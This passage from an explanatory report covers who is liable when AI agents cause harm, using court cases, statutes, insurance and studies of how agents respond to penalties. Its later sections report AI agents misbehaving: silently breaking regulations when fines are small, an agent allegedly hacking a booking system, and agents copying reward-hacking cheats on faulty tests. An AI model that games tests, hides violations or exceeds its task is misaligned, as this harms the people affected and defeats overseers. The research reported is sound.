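Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, an exception to courts' reluctance to compensate financial loss. He relied on what the airline told him, and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure it was right. The evicted family could try the same argument if the refusal letter wrongly told the mother she didn't qualify and she gave up her right to appeal as a result. However, the decision came from a small-claims dispute and doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned a chatbot's statement, so it doesn't settle who pays when an agent takes an action nobody asked for.

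*Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California, concerns whether a software company can be the agent of its customers. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools, and every one rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let much of the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent under the discrimination statutes because they had delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she let applicants aged 40 and over pursue the age claim together. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

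The autonomy of Workday's tools helped Mobley's claim, because Judge Lin distinguished tools that allegedly took part in the decision from software that merely carries out the employer's criteria. By that reasoning, a provider whose agent assesses housing applications is more exposed to liability than one that sells a spreadsheet. The family could use this argument only if the refusals were discriminatory, for example because they mostly affected disabled applicants, and if the relevant statute covered agents.

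### California's ban on blaming the agent

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred the kind of argument Air Canada tried. Under AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused" the harm. The state Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this defence, so the law is mainly a precaution.

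The industry association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The legislature amended the bill in September 2025. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's fault, and claimants must still prove every element of their case.

AB 316 therefore changes less than its wording suggests. It stops a defendant from using an agent's autonomy as a complete defense, so the housing office could not argue that the agent acted by itself. The office could still argue, on much the same facts, that the harm was unforeseeable because no careful office would have expected the agent to use an old tax record. A court would still have to decide what the office should have expected and done. As Srinivasan points out, AB 316 also doesn't specify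 which company must pay when several companies' agents acted together.

The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) warned that the law might lead to more lawsuits and higher insurance costs for state and local agencies that use AI. AB 316 removes a defence but not a city's immunity, so its effect on the housing office would depend on whether the family had a claim against the city to begin with.

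### Product liability and the EU directive

Product liability concerns the condition of the product, and its strict form doesn't require the claimant to prove the manufacturer was careless. American law recognises defects in manufacture, in design and in warnings. For a design defect, many states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The family could propose, as the alternative, an agent that checks the date on an income record. But American courts disagree about when software is a product, and they generally don't allow product liability claims for purely financial loss.

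The European Union has settled whether software counts. Its revised Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), replaces a directive from 1985. As Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, sets out, it covers standalone software, software that customers use online, and AI systems. It also makes claims about complex products easier to prove:

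- If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.
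- The manufacturer's liability doesn't shrink because a third party, such as a hurried officer, contributed to the damage.

The company can rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence. In a case about an agent, this defence might be the main point of dispute. A provider could say that nobody knew how to predict the behaviour that did the damage, and the claimant would reply that ordinary testing would have found it.

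However, the directive would probably do little for the evicted family. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. The mother might have a claim if the eviction made her clinically depressed, but not for the missing rent payment. One of the presumptions also depends on mandatory requirements, and the AI Act's duties for this kind of system don't apply yet.

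The new rules apply only to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 rules still govern older products. Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. However, national courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the state may owe damages for the delay.

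A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people like this family more by making ordinary negligence claims easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that several members of the European Parliament now see gaps in the law after recent incidents with AI agents, while Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, maintains that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks. The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, which may deter other providers but does not compensate the family.

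### Joint and several liability

Suppose a court finds that the family lost $6,000 and that the office was 60% at fault and the provider 40%. Under proportional liability, the office owes $3,600 and the provider $2,400. Under joint and several liability, the family can collect the full $6,000 from either one, but no more than $6,000 in total, and whoever pays more than its share can claim the excess from the other.

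The two rules give the same result if both defendants can pay. If the provider has gone bankrupt, the family gets $3,600 under proportional liability and $6,000 under joint and several liability, because the office must also pay the provider's $2,400 share. Joint and several liability is better for victims, but it can be harsh on a wealthy defendant that was only slightly at fault. California combines the two rules in negligence cases. Defendants are jointly liable for financial losses such as moving costs, but each owes only its own share of the damages for distress.

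*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how much money can depend on this choice. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her companion, Dillon Angulo. McGee, whose foot was on the accelerator, accepted that he was at fault. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold the system and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for.

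In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Florida largely uses proportional liability, so the plaintiffs could not collect McGee's share from Tesla. Under joint and several liability, they could have collected all $129 million from Tesla. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

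The verdict is encouraging for people who worry that courts will always blame the nearest human. The jury gave most of the fault to a driver who was clearly careless, but it also held the manufacturer responsible for a system that made his carelessness more likely. But this was one jury's decision about a product that required constant supervision, and it doesn't establish how juries will treat agents that work for hours by themselves.

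Each party's share of liability is harder to determine when several agents act in a chain. A manufacturer that buys a brake from a supplier knows which brake it is buying, and the law on component parts is based on that knowledge. Srinivasan observes that an AI agent may choose its components while it runs, so a court would have to decide whether the first agent's developer had assembled a product whose parts it never specified. She offers legislators three options: joint and several liability, proportional fault, or a presumption that the first agent's developer bears the main responsibility unless it can show otherwise. The first and third would suit the family better, because it could collect damages without first reconstructing the chain.

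### Draft rules in the US Congress

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would go further than any of the rules above, but it is only a draft. Its two Democratic sponsors and one Republican sponsor announced an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and, according to Targeted News Service, released a discussion draft on 2 December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

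The Medicare breach closely fits that rule because OpenAI did not intend its model to enter the portal, and Services Australia was a third party. The housing refusal fits less well. The mother is a third party, but the office wanted the agent to refuse some applicants, so a court would have to decide whether a wrongful refusal is an "unintended action" or a bad result of an intended one. If the provider built its agent on another company's model, the model's developer and the agent's provider would be different defendants.

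Two other federal proposals are narrower. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to a summary from the US Senate Judiciary Committee. To prove a defective design, a claimant would normally have to show that the developer could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative, although the text on congress.wiki relaxes this requirement for manifestly unreasonable designs.

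The AI LEAD Act also covers cases where the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the deployer may then be liable in the developer's place, and can try to recover the developer's share. The developer could not use its contract with the deployer to limit its liability unreasonably. This protects deployers like the housing office, which may have little power to negotiate with a large provider.

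### Whether the provider, the deployer or the user should pay

The best argument for making the provider pay is that it can prevent the most harm, because it knows how the agent works and can protect every customer's applicants with one correction. Lior says that the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, while those that host and deploy their models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. It would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with each party's final share based on its contribution to the harm.

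Alliance for the Future's *The Wrong Fix* objects to holding developers liable for how others use or modify their models, comparing this to holding Ford liable whenever a criminal misuses one of its cars. The comparison fits a fraudster who misuses a general-purpose model, but it works less well when an agent causes harm while carrying out an ordinary task, which is more like a car's brakes failing.

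The deployer decides what the agent does and who checks it. In the housing case, the provider had no control over the quota of forty cases. Victims can also identify the deployer. The family knows who sent the letter but may never learn which company supplied the model. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard to treat AI systems as medieval English law treated dogs. Owners would be responsible for their systems, and dangerous systems would be regulated more closely. New York City's chatbot, which told businesses that they could take a cut of workers' tips, is a low-risk system with a clear owner. The housing agent would be in the more dangerous group, since people can lose their homes because of its mistakes.

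The case for making the user pay depends on what the user asked for. Axios describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. He should clearly pay if he told it to use any means necessary, but he could hardly have expected a hack if he simply asked for a place. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, which is generally wary of expanding liability, still asks whether individuals and small businesses with little technical knowledge should bear all these risks.

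The most sensible arrangement is probably to let the victim claim the whole loss from the deployer, and let the deployer recover from the provider whatever part was due to the agent's design. The victim then needs to identify only one defendant, and the deployer and the provider, who hold most of the records, can argue about how to divide the loss. Consumers who use agents for private errands have neither the records nor the money for that argument, so in their case the victim should usually claim from the provider first.

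### Strict liability or negligence

A court or legislature also has to decide whether the defendant should pay only if it was careless. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The law makes people who do these things pay for the damage even if they took reasonable precautions, because the activities are uncommon and can endanger others even when done carefully. Weil would apply the same rule to frontier AI.

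The strongest reason for strict liability is that courts can't identify every useful precaution. Under negligence, a developer needs to take only the precautions that a court might later say it should have taken. Under strict liability, it pays for all the harm, so it also has a reason to look for precautions that nobody outside the company knows about, or to delay a launch. This argument gets stronger as agents become more autonomous, because harm is harder to trace to a particular careless decision when an agent chooses its own steps. Victims then lose more negligence cases, even when the developer could have taken more care.

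The main objection to strict liability is that it discourages innovation. The Institute for Law & AI replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. But developers don't receive all the benefits they create. Suppose a system is worth $100 million to society, earns its developer $20 million and causes $30 million of harm. Society is $70 million better off with the system, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $10 million and might never release it. Under negligence, a careful developer would release it, and the victims would bear the $30 million. A developer could sometimes raise its prices to cover the difference, though a provider of free software could not.

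Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by Axios, doubts that American courts will impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts consider AI socially useful. Claimants would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and norms for these are still forming. Calo thinks negligence liability can still push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security. According to Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, considers it premature to rely on existing tort law, the law of civil wrongs, because these norms are immature. He also fears that differing state rules would hurt small developers.

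A compromise is to reserve strict liability for the worst cases. Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. The bill would not help with smaller harms, such as the eviction of one family. For decisions like the housing refusal, a presumption of fault seems better than either extreme. If an agent breaks a written rule and somebody is harmed, the deployer would have to show that its checks were adequate. This puts the burden of proof on the party that has the records, and a careful deployer could still avoid liability.

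### Insurance

A liability rule does little for a victim if the defendant has no money. A small provider might sell its agent to a thousand offices and go bankrupt after the first large claim. Compulsory insurance, which many countries require for cars, would ensure that money is available for victims. Insurers also have a reason to inspect the companies they cover and to charge careless ones more. If the premium depended on the officer's workload, the housing office would pay every year for the risk its quota creates, instead of only after a lawsuit.

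Insurers first have to estimate the risk, but Douglas reports in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that the unpredictability of AI models makes foreseeability and causation difficult for them to assess. Many of the resulting losses may also occur at the same time. Suppose a thousand offices each have a 1% chance of a serious claim in a year. If the risks are independent, an insurer can expect about ten claims and is very unlikely to get thirty. If all the offices use the same agent and the 1% is the chance of a faulty update that causes a claim at every office, the average is still ten, but the insurer gets a thousand claims at once in one year out of a hundred.

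Some insurers have responded by withdrawing coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI in January 2026. An office could therefore believe its general policy covers the agent and discover after an eviction that it doesn't. Making insurance compulsory before insurers are willing to sell it would in effect ban small providers, so governments might have to start with high-risk uses or cover the largest losses themselves. Insurance can also weaken the incentive to be careful if every customer pays the same premium. The *AI Liability Report* (2025) from ARI, an American advocacy group, compares several approaches to harm by AI agents and recommends more research on combining them.

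### Whether a certificate should reduce liability

Some legislators want to protect developers from liability if they have their systems certified or publish information about them. SB 813, a California bill that was in committee in June 2025, would have courts presume that a developer is not liable if a private body chosen by the state's attorney general has certified its system. Claimants could rebut this presumption. In Congress, the RISE Act of 2025 proposed to protect developers from lawsuits if they published information about how they train their models and what the models are meant to do, according to VentureBeat (2025).

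Legal protection for certified companies would give companies a strong reason to seek certification and let them know in advance what the law requires of them. That could help a small provider that can't afford years of litigation. But companies already have reasons to prefer a lenient auditor, and if certification also shielded them from liability, victims would bear the losses that result from lenient audits.

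Ordinary negligence law has long treated compliance with a standard as evidence of care but not proof. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the owners of two American tugboats lost their customers' barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and the owners argued that most of the industry did without them. The court held them liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. AI certification is newer than radio was then, so there is even less reason to assume current standards are high enough.

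A certificate should therefore count in its holder's favour only on the point the examiner tested, and only while the holder keeps to the certificate's conditions. The auditing firm's certificate would help the provider if somebody claimed the filter had failed, but it would not help the office defend the officer's workload. A certificate covering the filter and the officers together, with a daily limit on cases, would have helped the family, because it would have proved that the office knew the safe limit and exceeded it.

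Insurers can reward certification without reducing anyone's right to compensation. A housing office with a good certificate could get a lower premium, while a family it wrongly refused would still have the same claim. If the certificate turned out to be worthless, the insurer, rather than the family, would lose money.

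## Whether one standard can judge people and artificial agents

Suppose an officer in another city, working without any AI, refuses a similar family because she too relies on last year's tax record. Both families were entitled to the money and both lose their homes, so it would be unfair to give only one of them a remedy. But it would be strange to discipline the officer and the agent in the same way, since only the officer has a job to lose. These reactions are compatible, because a forum could hold people and agents to the same standard of conduct without demanding the same explanation from them or imposing the same consequences.

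### The same standard of conduct

In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), the legal scholar Ryan Abbott argues that the law should treat people and AI systems alike when they do the same work. If a company must pay for all harm its machines cause, but for harm its staff cause only when they were careless, it may keep using staff even when the machines are safer. Abbott would therefore have courts compare a machine's act with what a reasonable person would have done. Once machines are clearly safer than people, he would judge people by what a reasonable machine would have done.

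Courts already ignore many differences between people. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, although she was doing her best. A pedestrian's injuries are just as bad whether the driver is a beginner, an expert or software.

Abbott's last step is harder to accept. The housing agent can check the date on every document in a file almost instantly, so it has little excuse for not doing so, but an officer with twelve minutes per case may have a good one. If courts expected her to match the agent, they would find fault with many people who do the job well. She can also phone an employer, which the agent may be unable to do. It seems better to apply one rule about what the office owes families, such as no refusal without proof of current income, and to let the expected precautions depend on what each decision-maker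 can do.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets a human benchmark for self-driving vehicles. The transport secretary may authorise a vehicle only if it can travel acceptably safely and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The principles for judging safety must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall.

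The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on a draft of those principles, explains that the benchmark is not the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or otherwise impaired. Britain's Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had considered three benchmarks: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. When a previous government proposed the competent and careful driver, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against.

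Some critics consider that benchmark too low for a machine that never gets tired. The government replies that nobody has defined a higher standard that can be measured, and that a stricter test could delay vehicles that would save lives. It cites research by the American robotaxi company Waymo, which found that its vehicles had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had. If that is right, at least one company can already easily outperform the average driver.

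The housing office has an even better reason not to use the average officer as the standard for its agent. Her error rate partly reflects her quota of forty cases, so an agent that merely matched it would repeat the mistakes of a badly run office. It is fairer to compare the agent with a competent officer who has enough time to read the file.

The UK Parliament also protected the person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. While the vehicle drives itself, that person commits no offence arising from the way it drives. A defendant who relies on this protection has to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time. The main exception is for people who don't take over within the time allowed after the vehicle asks them to.

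Britain judges the machine's conduct by a human standard but does not make the machine liable in place of a person. Every authorised vehicle must have a company behind it, called the authorised self-driving entity, which is responsible for keeping the vehicle up to standard and must have a good reputation and sound finances. Compensation is handled separately under an Act of 2018, by which the vehicle's insurer generally pays the victims and can then claim from whoever was at fault.

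The main parts of this scheme are not yet in force. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the detailed regulations.

The rules for handing control of a vehicle back to its user would also work well in an office. The vehicle must give the user enough time to prepare, keep driving safely in the meantime, and handle the situation safely if the user doesn't respond. A blocked refusal at the housing office is similar to a request to take over. If the same rules applied there, the officer would be accountable for a case only if she had enough time for it, and a refusal that nobody had properly reviewed would not be sent.

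### When thousands of agents share one flaw

An average error rate can also mislead because copies of an agent tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that officers across the country wrongly refuse 3% of 100,000 eligible families a year, and that an agent would wrongly refuse only 2%, which is 1,000 fewer families. If the officers' mistakes are independent, a wrongly refused family that asks a second officer to decide has a 97% chance of success, so only about 90 families would be wrongly refused twice. But suppose the agent's 2,000 mistakes all involve families who live on foster-care payments, because it counts those payments as salary. Every copy would refuse these families however often they applied.

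A shared flaw is also easier to find and correct, provided that somebody looks at all the copies together. Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake once in 10,000 decisions. An office that makes 5,000 decisions a year would see the mistake about once every two years and would probably dismiss it as a rare accident. A thousand such offices using the same agent would see it about ten times a week in total. If they pooled their records, somebody could notice the pattern within weeks, and the provider could correct every copy at once. Otherwise, the agent would keep harming about 500 families a year.

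Comparison with the human average is therefore too weak a test for an agent with thousands of copies. The agent should also stay below a maximum error rate for each group that a shared flaw might affect, such as foster families, and the number of copies should grow only as evidence accumulates. The British scheme partly meets these requirements. One authorisation can cover every vehicle of a type, but it must specify where and in what circumstances the vehicles may drive themselves, and the transport secretary has to assess the whole fleet's performance every year. A good result for the fleet could still hide a flaw that affects only one group, such as wheelchair users.

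### The same demand for an explanation

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people apply a double standard when they demand more transparency from algorithms than from human officials. An officer isn't expected to explain a decision by describing what happened in her brain. Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein (2024) similarly argue in *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* that human decisions also come from processes that people can't fully observe. On this view, either decision-maker should give the family the same kind of explanation, one that refers to the file and the rules.

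Agents can often provide explanations of that kind. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve language models recommend suppliers for a company's purchases. An environmental regulation covered large purchases, but the suppliers with the relevant certificate cost nearly twice as much as the others. The model mentioned the rule in 96% of the 6,743 recommendations that broke it, so an attentive reader could have caught those violations. The rest gave only reasons such as price. Models that broke the rule less often were not always more open about it. Mistral Small and Qwen 3.5 were among the four most compliant models, but had the highest shares of silent violations (7.4% and 6.6%).

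An agent's stated reasons may leave out what influenced it, but so may a person's. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people confidently gave wrong explanations for their own behavior. But a tribunal has some reason to believe an officer, because she can lose her job or be prosecuted for lying, and an agent faces no comparable penalty.

The British Act deals with this by letting the transport secretary require the company to provide information about how or why a vehicle broke a traffic law, and to send someone who works or used to work for it to answer questions. Withholding the information or giving false information is an offence. A housing tribunal could likewise ask in both cities why anyone treated an old tax record as current. The officer would answer for herself, and the director and the provider's engineers would answer for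 the agent.

They should also have to say how many other families this happened to, which would be unreasonable to ask of one officer. Every copy of the agent may have made the same mistake, so an explanation that covers only one family is incomplete.

### Whether an agent can be a moral agent

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued that a system can be a moral agent without having a mind. It has to interact with its surroundings, change its own state without an outside prompt, adapt its rules in response to experience, and be capable of doing moral good or harm. They call such a system accountable but not responsible. If it causes harm, people can censure it by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it, but blaming it would make no sense.

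This has the advantage of letting people call the agent's refusal wrong before they have found a person at fault. But Floridi and Sanders use "accountable" differently from Bovens, since their agent owes nobody an explanation. An engineer could also replace a faulty brake without calling it a moral agent, so it isn't obvious that Floridi and Sanders's forms of censure need the concept of moral agency.

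Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues go further and would delegate some responsibility to the AI system. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating responsibility as a role that society assigns because doing so encourages good behaviour. People would be responsible for designing, supervising and updating the system, and the system for carrying out its tasks ethically. The system would need ethical constraints in its training and a way to assess its decisions before acting. One reason they give is that an agent can act much faster than anyone can supervise it.

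They also say that ultimate responsibility stays with people, so it is hard to tell what the agent's share is. If the agent fails in its role, the family still has to turn to the people who gave the agent that role. The proposal is more convincing as advice about design, because an agent that checks its own proposals may well do less harm.

Others reserve responsibility for people. Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues quote the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, who says that AI applications are obviously not responsible and that the wider system of people and technology has to be. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues similarly hold that people should remain in control of such systems and therefore morally responsible for them. The best argument for this view is practical. If an agent could take the blame, everyone else involved could use it to avoid blame themselves, as Air Canada tried to do with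 its chatbot. The drawback is that people must sometimes accept that a harm occurred and nobody was to blame.

### Legal duties and personhood

The law could give agents duties without giving them rights or settling whether they are moral agents. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors propose that developers design agents to refuse to break a broad set of laws, even when the person in charge orders it. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their user and have neither a conscience nor a fear of prison. An agent's act would be judged by whether it would be illegal if a person did it, so agents and people would share a standard of conduct but not face the same consequences.

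At the housing office, a legal duty of this kind would help most against unlawful orders. Köbis and colleagues found that GPT-4 carried out far more dishonest requests than human agents did. A law-following agent would refuse a manager's order to turn away eligible families. The duty would have helped the mother of two less, because her case involved a mistake about a record rather than an unlawful instruction.

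In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving some future AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue. Their argument concerns powerful systems with goals of their own, and it does not depend on whether those systems can suffer. Such a system has little to lose by attacking first if it can own nothing and people can switch it off at any time, but it would benefit from continued peace if it could trade with people. A court could also take away property that the system owned.

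It is hard to see how this would work for the housing agent. There is no good evidence that it wants money for itself, and the office might run fifty copies, so a court would have to decide which copy owned what. A provider could also set up the agent as a legal person with very little money and tell victims to sue it. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that companies could use artificial persons as liability shields in this way.

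On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). Companies are legal persons and courts still punish their directors, as supporters of personhood can point out. But it took detailed law to make directors liable, and victims of undercapitalised companies still often go unpaid. When an agent has a solvent owner, the owner's liability already gives the victim everything that personhood would.

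The pope's objection is weaker if an agent has no owner. Farrar reports that the Harvard group that compares AI systems to dogs also describes "wolves", dangerous systems for which nobody can be held accountable. An example would be a network of agents that earns money, writes software and creates further agents after its makers have lost control. A court could in theory seize the network's money if the law recognised the network as an owner. However, shutting it down would probably be more urgent than suing it, just as medieval communities killed wolves rather than taking them to court.

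Which consequences make sense also depends on their purpose. *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (Walker-Munro and Assaad, 2022) distinguishes civil liability, which usually leads to compensation, from criminal liability, which can lead to prison, both to punish the offender and to protect the public. In one of its examples, a pilot attacks a refugee convoy because sensor drones wrongly identified it as a military target. The state could compensate the refugees' families whoever made the error. Prison would make sense only for a person who was at fault, whether the pilot or someone else.

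### How people divide the blame

Public opinion may not be a reliable way to choose between these positions. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about fatal crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one of them made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues warned that leaving safety standards to juries could therefore be too lenient on manufacturers.

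Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants about a bank hack involving a person and an AI system. In some versions, the person ordered the AI to hack bank accounts. In others, the person asked only for money and the AI chose to get it by hacking. They then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the person did the hacking. The table gives the average blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

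| What the party did | Blame if a person did it | Blame if an AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked because of the order | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose hacking as the way to get money | 94 | 74 |

People blamed a person 20 to 40 points more than an AI system for the same conduct, so they did not apply one standard. They did consider the AI's autonomy, mostly blaming the user when the AI followed the user's order to hack and the AI when it chose to hack. But they did not see the AI as significantly more of a cause when it had also chosen the goal.

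These judgments can help predict what a jury might do, but they don't show what the standard should be. In another of Carro and Lagnado's experiments, participants read about the same request for money, but with the AI system described as a language model and a tool that carried out its plans. The user's average blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user's actions were the same. Mentioning a developer who had skipped safety tests also reduced the user's blame, but hardly changed the AI's. A provider's lawyer could exploit this by describing an agent as a collection of parts.

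The earlier studies that Carro and Lagnado review also have conflicting results. People blamed automated vehicles more than humans in some studies, but blamed a farm robot less than a person or a company that made the same decision. Even a consistent majority could be wrong. If most people blamed the housing officer because she was the only human named on the file, that would be a reason to explain her working conditions to them, not to punish her.

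### Whether penalties change what an agent does

People often impose consequences to influence future behaviour, so it matters whether agents respond to consequences too. In Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing experiment, ten of the twelve models always followed the rule when the prompt stated it as a requirement and mentioned no penalty. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, about what the company would save by breaking the rule, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4's from 100% to 48%. Five models still always complied. With a large fine and a likely audit, Gemini returned to 100%.

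People can react the same way. In a study of Israeli daycare centres, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a small fine. Parents had apparently felt obliged to be on time, but came to treat the fine as the price of being late.

News of another company's fine had the opposite effect on some models. When the prompt described the regulation without an explicit command and mentioned the small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time. Adding that another company had been fined raised this to 92%. Each of these rates comes from 25 or fewer trials, so small differences between models mean little, but these changes are too large to be due to chance. This is an odd kind of deterrence, because the company would have paid the fine and nothing would have happened to the model. The model was responding to a description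 of a penalty, much as it responds to other information in its prompt. When the user mentioned an urgent deadline instead, every model's compliance fell to 9% or lower.

Actual penalties seem to have less effect. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) uses a game in which players can contribute tokens to a common pool and then pay to punish one another. When players could punish, final-round contributions rose by about twelve tokens among humans but fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens among agents.

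*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town where agents could steal from, intimidate and punch one another. In one study, agents received 57 sanctions for such acts, and the sanctioned agent offended again after 49 of them. The median time to the next offence was one hour of simulated time. This is weak evidence about agents in general, because 54 of the sanctions went to one agent that had been instructed to "manufacture productive conflict". All the agents also used a Grok model, and the researchers had designed the system they were testing.

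Still, punishing an artificial agent may often fail, because punishment works best on someone who remembers it, dislikes it and expects to be in a similar position again. A copy of the housing agent may start each case with no memory of the last one, and nobody has shown that it dislikes anything.

### Rejected cheating and named safety leads

In a team, holding one member to account can influence the others. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, using programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Correct code failed that test, so an agent could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. It could also stop and report the fault. In many of the experiments, agents could read code their teammates had submitted, labeled to show whether the system had accepted it.

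When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Rejection helped, but many agents still cheated. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34%) cheated anyway. When agents read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate had been penalised, 68% still copied the cheat, compared with 96% when they read only that the system had accepted it.

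A likely explanation is that a rejected cheat still contains a working method. Some of those 59 agents might have cheated even without seeing one, since 33% of agents in another experiment cheated before any teammate had submitted anything. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

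Timing mattered too. When an honest agent warned its teammates in the team chat, 20% cheated if the record had no label on the cheat, but 82% did if the record showed it as accepted. The housing officer's release of the blocked refusal might have a similar effect if copies of the agent could read past decisions, because they would see that an old tax record had led to a final refusal. An office could reduce this risk by keeping disputed decisions out of the agents' shared records until someone has reviewed them, although Vaid did not test whether removing a cheat stops it from spreading.

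Assigning responsibility beforehand has had better results. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of a manager and eight programmers. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no solution could do both. Teams tended to leave more patients with sepsis untreated to save money. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents' software. With two less capable models, the gap was five points or less.

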